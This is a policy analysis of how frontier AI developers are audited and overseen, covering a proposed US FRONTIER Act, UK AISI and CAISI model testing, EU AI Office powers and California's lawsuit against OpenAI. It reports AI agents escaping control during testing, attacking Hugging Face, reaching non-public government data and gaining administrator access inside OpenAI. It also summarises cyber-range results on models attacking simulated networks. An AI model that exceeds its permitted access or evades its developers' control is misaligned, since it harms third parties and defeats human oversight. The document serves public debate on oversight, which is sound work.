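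To get a licence, a verification organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The department would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete or if models the organisation had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The second rule would not apply if the organisation had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, but the developer had failed to carry it out.

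The verifiers' remit includes models that a company uses only internally, which is a clear improvement on Transluce's terms at OpenAI.

In other respects the remit is much narrower than Brundage and colleagues propose. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons, committing certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or evading control, so addiction to chatbots would not count.

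The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure either precisely, so a great deal depends on the verifier's judgement. A developer that expected its model to speed up cancer research could cite that benefit to defend a fairly high chance of disaster.

### A weak framework followed perfectly

Suppose Larkfield, embarrassed by its earlier audit, rewrites its safety framework. The new version requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 90% on the virology test, up from 40%. Staff have to run the test just once, and the only safeguard below the new threshold is a sentence in the terms of service that forbids users to make weapons.

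Larkfield's staff test its next model once, with the model's refusals switched off as the framework requires, and it scores 70%. They record the score accurately, publish the terms of service and release the model.

A compliance auditor reads the logs, interviews the staff and finds that Larkfield kept every promise. The favourable report is correct, but the public learns almost nothing from it about whether the model is safe. Under the bill, the auditor recommends ways for Larkfield to comply better with its framework, but Larkfield already complies completely.

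Compliance audits could reward companies for promising little. A competitor with a strict framework of fifty detailed commitments would probably break a few, so its audit report would look worse than Larkfield's.

The bill offers some protection against this. Larkfield would have to publish its reasons for changing the framework, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for all frameworks, which might rule out a one-sentence safeguard. But most of what the bill requires in a framework is a description of the developer's own practices, including how it identifies its thresholds. The department would have to write strict rules to prevent a threshold as high as Larkfield's.

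A licensed verifier could reject the threshold itself. It might report that a model scoring 70% needs filters on dangerous requests and recommend that Larkfield restore the old limit. Larkfield would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. The department would receive that judgement within 30 days of Larkfield getting the report.

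Larkfield could still refuse to change anything. Under the bill's July text, it could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give the verifier access or answer the verifier's report, but not for rejecting the advice. The Commerce Secretary could restrict the model by emergency order, but only if the catastrophic risk was imminent.

Fathom supports the bill and wants this gap closed so that the government can press companies to fix weaknesses earlier. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, as Broadband Breakfast reports. This is probably her most important change, because without it a verifier can do little more than complain in public when a company refuses to fix a problem.

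Even then, the adequacy check would not apply to some companies. If Larkfield had earned $4 billion over three years, it would need only the compliance audit, however dangerous its model was.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Few organisations can do this work now, and METR already has commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI. A law requiring every large developer to hire an auditor in the same year would badly strain the field's capacity.

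Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that organisations that lack some of the necessary skills hire subcontractors or work in groups. The U.S. House of Representatives bill allows a verifier to do the same, as long as it remains responsible for the whole assessment. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand.

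The bill also delays the adequacy duty until the department has licensed a verifier that can take on a client. This is fair to developers, who could not comply without a verifier to hire. However, if the department were slow to grant licences, or no applicant met its standard, developers could go for years without an adequacy assessment.

The compliance audit has no such delay, so poor quality is the bigger worry there. An auditor must show competence, including experience of "employing or contracting with" specialists in frontier AI safety, so a general consultancy that had hired two such specialists might qualify.

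The shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase the duty in, as Illinois has done by waiting until 2028. It is a weaker reason to keep audits voluntary, because organisations are more likely to train auditors if they know companies will have to hire them.

### Whether the law would protect incumbents

Rules with high fixed costs usually favour companies that can afford large compliance departments. The suspicion that audit requirements favour large AI developers is stronger because Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois. Rebecca Kern, a journalist at the policy news service The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that a federal bill based on those laws would meet less resistance from industry for that reason.

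The FRONTIER Act's thresholds address most of this objection. A start-up that has spent $100 million on AI does not need an annual audit, and a company that has spent $1 billion can pay for one. The licensed verifiers would probably cost more, but they would work only with the very largest developers.

If anything, the bill may be too generous to smaller companies. The department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a developer might build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations and fall outside the law.

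### Whether auditors would compete on leniency

Under the bill, each developer would choose its own verifier. If several organisations held licences, the one known for mild reports might win the most business.

Fathom expects competition to make verifiers improve their methods, and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work proves poor. This is only partly convincing, because a verifier's customers are the companies it judges, and they may prefer a quick, friendly assessment to a severe one. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years before anything exposed its mistakes.

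Other parts of the bill are more reassuring. The verifier would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate a milder version first. The department could also order an extra assessment to check the verifier's findings. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources.

But the July text has no rule against replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, and it doesn't extend the ban on fees that depend on the result to verifiers. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. The department could and should add similar terms to its conflict-of-interest rules, because the case for competing verifiers depends on them.

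The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would risk a billion-dollar claim for an audit fee. But protection this broad removes one reason for a verifier to be careful.

### Whether federal audits should replace state ones

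The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal audit duty would therefore replace Illinois's.

The technology industry wants a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the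 association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little indication of what audits would cost.

A better argument for uniformity in auditing is that skilled auditors are scarce, and slightly different audits of one developer for different states would waste their time by repeating most of the same work.

Critics reply that Congress could lock in weak rules while the technology changes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers signed a letter in June against the three-year freeze on state laws in the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, has since said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that draft the best federal framework proposed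 for frontier AI safety, but thought its pre-emption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

The July bill's ban on state rules covers fewer subjects than the draft's, but it is worse in one way because it has no expiry date. The ban would also take effect immediately, while developers would have up to a year to arrange their first federal audit. Illinois could therefore lose its power to require audits before any federal audit had taken place.

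Trahan's November revisions would turn the ban into what she calls "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has similarly argued that Congress should build on the strongest state protections.

A federal minimum is better because it keeps Illinois's option open if the federal audits prove weak. But someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this difficulty. If a state required audits twice a year but let auditors own shares in the companies they audited, its law would require more frequent audits than the federal one but allow less independent auditors. Courts might take years to settle such cases.

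### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. On 23 July the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a full House vote in December.

The midterm elections have since changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Kern thinks Democrats could hold out for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting the concessions made in the current Congress. Trahan's revisions also suggest a move toward stronger safeguards, but by the end of November she had published only a summary of them.

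Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. A stronger version might pass the House easily and still fail, because President Trump could veto it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If Congress does not act, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States will be in Illinois in 2028.

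## The case for a government testing institute: the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart

Taxpayers fund a government testing institute, so unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, it has no clients to lose when it reports an unwelcome result. It can also use classified information that governments share with few outsiders. A tester may need such information to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, or whether its hacking could get past a military network's defences. Unlike METR or Apollo, the institute also answers to ministers, whom voters can remove.

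A government that tests models itself also depends less on what companies choose to tell it. Frontier developers may have good reasons to warn about their own products, but they "also have economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", according to a comment in Axios' *AI+ Government*. If a company announces that its new model is dangerously good at hacking, officials need some way to check whether it is exaggerating to promote the product.

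### What UK AISI is

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Research Professional News. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but he added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

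The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing, according to AISI's *About* in mid-2026. Its chief technology officer, who used to work at OpenAI, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

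The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power over developers. Companies let it test models before release under voluntary agreements, and it cannot demand a model, search a company's records or delay a launch. In July 2025 a parliamentary question asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister answered that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

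### One evaluation, from access to publication

UK AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows what a government test involves. Anthropic gave the institute access before deployment, and the institute tested how well the model could attack computer systems when told to. It published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

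They began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. On the harder challenges, each model had five attempts on average and could use up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. No model could complete an expert-level challenge until April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

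Each of these challenges tests a single skill, while a real attacker has to combine many. So the institute built "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens for each. No model had done so before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

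Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment. The testers concluded little from this because the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers and was never properly tested on the industrial ones.

The institute also cautioned that neither range had staff defending it or the usual defensive software, and that Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside them, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute also expected the model to do better with a larger token budget, so the published scores may understate its ability.

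In May the institute published new results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anthropic had since supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. April's finding that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower" was therefore out of date, although the model's name had not changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

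With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. By a standard statistical calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" are better evidence that the newer version had improved.

The May post also reported the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and both new models then beat that trend. But the institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so the test had become too easy to measure either model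 properly.

These two posts explain a good deal about how the institute tests models and how far to trust the scores, but neither gives the terms of access or states whether Anthropic and OpenAI could object to the text before publication. METR's October agreement with Anthropic is clearer on that point.

### Models and safeguards, but not the developer's own records

UK AISI tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models and suggests fixes to the companies (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

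The institute does not mention reviewing how developers run their evaluations, or checking their incident reports, when it describes its work. It says it has "privileged access to their development approaches" and helps support companies' safety decisions, so its staff may well see some of this material in private. But it has not described any project like METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report. If Larkfield gave the institute its new model, the institute could discover that the reported virology score was too low, but it would have no way to find an incident that Larkfield had filed among the software bugs.

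That could change a little. In October Narayan announced that the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that he also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament. These would help ensure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", but he did not say who would review them.

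### CAISI and its agreements

The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the renamed center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

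On 5 May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the two earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies can take part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* adds that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A private evaluator would struggle to match this access and expertise.

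Congress and the administration have given CAISI few resources. Transformer puts its funding at about $15 million this year, roughly a sixth of UK AISI's, and its staff at less than a third of UK AISI's. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily, as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

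CAISI has had little say in the decisions that matter most. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models a few days before the administration imposed export controls on them, but Transformer's account of the decision gives far more weight to a struggle among presidential advisers. The US government has now restricted a frontier model, which Britain has no specific law to do, but nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

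Transformer also points out that the company documents crediting UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities listed none from CAISI. This may mean CAISI found fewer, but companies choose whom to credit in a system card, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

### The June directive and the case for publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government early access to those models. The order states that it does not authorise the government to require a licence for releasing a model. It does not name CAISI, though officials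 must consult the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST.

Later that month, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees.

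Despite the pause, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. But a government has reasons to publicise the faults of a foreign rival's model, so this is weak evidence that CAISI could publish a bad result for an American one. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided for public transparency about testing either, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so for American models the directive mostly reinforced existing secrecy.

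In August the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, then declined to release it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed*). The companies being tested therefore know more about the government's standard than the public does. If an official announces that a model has passed, outsiders cannot tell how hard the test was.

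There is a decent argument for some of this secrecy, besides the danger of publishing the evidence. Companies may share more if they know their weaknesses won't be publicized. Officials can also act on a private result, for example by warning hospitals and banks to fix a flaw.

Republican senator Ted Budd made the case for publication in a letter of 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's role and asked only that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible.

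Budd has the better argument, because officials can publish a result while keeping the dangerous details secret. The best evidence is UK AISI's posts on Mythos Preview, which reported how often the model took over a network, what the test left out and which basic precautions organisations should take, without explaining how to carry out any step of the attack.

### What happens when access stops

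In August 2026 Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*), but within weeks it had begun to lose that access.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. On 22 September, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the institute until US authorities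 had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before foreign partners saw the models, according to a senior official in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It was asking to go first, not for a permanent ban, and the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. He sounded less certain than in August, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the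 permanence of any outcome".

In May 2024, a Commons committee had already expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models. It asked the next government to publicly name any company that refused to submit one, according to Wired-Gov. Naming might embarrass a reluctant company, but it would have done little in September, when the companies could reply that their own government had asked them to wait.

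Defenders of the voluntary system reply that it has worked most of the time. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that close collaboration had let the institute test more than 30 models and was "the best way to proceed" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Companies may well be more open with scientists who cannot fine them. But in the September episode a third party intervened, and Britain's good relations with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it no protection.

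### Whether a government can both test and promote

Governments want AI companies to invest and create jobs. When the UK government renamed AISI in 2025, it used the same press release to promise to protect citizens from dangerous AI and to announce a new agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, and is industry's main government contact for testing. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State for this reason, according to Transformer.

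A tester in this position could please its ministers without falsifying anything, by giving a friendly company the benefit of the doubt or by publishing a model's impressive abilities while keeping quiet about its weak safeguards. Politics can also work against a company, as Burns's removal suggests, and an evaluator is not very independent if its leaders fear for their jobs.

However, governments have strong reasons of their own to want accurate tests of whether AI models can help with hacking or weapons. Ministers who welcome Anthropic's investment also run hospitals and tax offices that a hostile user of its models could attack. This self-interest is a weaker safeguard on subjects that ministers find inconvenient or have left out of the institute's remit, such as bias.

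Legislation could make an institute harder to sideline. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, but developers would still take part voluntarily.

### The argument over statutory powers in Britain

In January 2025 the British government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models (Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025)). By August 2026 Britain still had no dedicated AI law, and Narayan said only that ministers would consider one if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

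The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the institute into a regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards. This would let the people who understand the models best act on what they find. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's work before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Her example is a stronger argument for giving the institute power than against its testing, because even a perfect report could not have stopped the release.

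A 2024 report from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, urged the government to resist calls to make the AI Security Institute a regulator and to keep it as an independent scientific body at arm's length from ministers. The report also warned against introducing rigid rules too early and preferred to strengthen existing regulators, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* explains. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which have a stake in lighter regulation, helped develop the report. Still, its concern about combining testing with regulation is fair. A company that expects a fine will have its lawyers deal with the testers, and a regulator that has approved a model may be slow to publish evidence that the approval was wrong.

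In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed that ministers decide how much risk the country should accept, UK AISI supply the evidence, and a new regulator enforce the rules. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. The committee listed ten weaknesses in the present system, including the lack of a legal power to access models and of any duty to report incidents and near misses.

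This is the most convincing of the three proposals. It would keep scientists from also being enforcers, as the Tony Blair Institute recommends, while giving someone the power that UK AISI lacks. It would also add a check of developers' own claims, which UK AISI has not publicly carried out.

The government has not gone nearly so far. Its October plans mention reporting serious incidents and near misses, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). She added that the duty to report might fall only on the operators of essential services, the likely victims of an incident, and not on the companies whose models caused it.

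Even the committee's regulator would have trouble with a repeat of September. Parliament could make access for testers a condition of selling a model in Britain, and most developers would probably comply to keep their customers. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States, so Britain had no sale to block. Parliament could try to bind Anthropic through the other models it sells in Britain, but the company might then have to choose between a British legal duty and a request from the White House.

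## The case for public authorities that can compel answers

In September, UK AISI could only wait while Anthropic and OpenAI held back their new models. METR can complain publicly about a redaction, but it cannot make Anthropic hand over a file. Because of this weakness, people who want public authorities to check AI companies argue that a company with something to hide will cooperate only if refusing would hurt it more than answering. Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to demand documents, punish a false or missing reply and, if necessary, keep a model off the market.

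Suppose an outside evaluator suspects that Larkfield has recorded an incident as a software bug and asks for the full list of bugs. Larkfield can refuse or end the arrangement, and the evaluator can do little except tell the public. If a regulator with the legal power to compel disclosure asks for the same list, Larkfield has to hand it over, accept a penalty, or falsify it and risk discovery.

The European Union has given all three powers to one body. American officials are trying to achieve a similar result with consumer-protection and nuisance laws that were not written for AI.

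### The AI Office's powers, step by step

Until 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, could only engage informally with developers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. Since 2 August, the office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act.

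The process usually begins with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for documents that show whether it has met its duties. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

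If Larkfield's answers were insufficient, the AI Office could run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It could also do this to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. It could appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The office could then rerun the virology test instead of relying on Larkfield's score.

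After a bad result, Article 93 lets the Commission require Larkfield to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. The Commission may first hold talks in which Larkfield offers commitments, and it can make those binding.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield's sales were €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The Commission doesn't have to complete the earlier steps first. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

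These powers have limits. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply with the Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A ban on sales also has little effect on a model that nobody sells in Europe, and Britain would have had the same difficulty with Mythos 5.1.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

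OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the office documents about the summer's incidents. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). If the report is right, this is good evidence for compulsion, because two companies that say they want outside scrutiny had not volunteered enough to satisfy the authority responsible for it.

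On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies replied on 24 November.

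In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

After four months, the AI Office was still at the first step with OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a normal pace for a regulator building a case that may end up in court, but in the same period OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Even where it has the legal power to act, the Commission also has a political reason to hesitate before using it against the most valuable US companies. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July.

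### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The AI Office's biggest legal problem may be that the summer's incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents may therefore begin only once a developer puts the model on the EU market. Constantin reports that other lawyers also think the exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach.

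The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them, as KultureGeek points out. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model already on sale, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that only one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

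OpenAI could answer that Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition, so the dispute would again depend on the exemption. Judges could plausibly decide either way. If the companies won, the AI Office could investigate a chatbot on sale in Paris but might have no authority over a more dangerous model that its developer used only internally. Transluce's terms at OpenAI have a similar gap.

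### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates the subpoena to October, while the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates it to September. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

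Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Lawyers have long brought nuisance claims over problems like polluted water. Bonta argues that unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

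Beyond its claims about Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that the company's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

The complaint also states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's public statement cited "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these self-reported cases are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A "loss of control" could presumably be anything from an attack on another company to an agent breaking a rule on OpenAI's own network. Until the public knows what OpenAI counted, it can learn little from the figure about how much danger anyone was in.

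OpenAI gave the number to an office that could subpoena the company, which gives some support to the case for compulsion. But OpenAI might have given the same number to an official who only asked. The subpoena also has not produced everything Bonta wanted. His office says OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, so the full scope of the problem remains unknown. The lawsuit gives the state's lawyers stronger powers, because in a civil case they can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal.

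Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total would be far higher if the court instead counted, for example, each misled customer as a separate violation. Still, the order to change its practices is probably the most important remedy, because a judge could use it to set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models.

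OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had worked extensively to understand and address misaligned behaviour since the attack. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

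Pusateri's complaint about selective enforcement is fair, because Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. But it does not defend OpenAI against the claim that it misled people about its own testing. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

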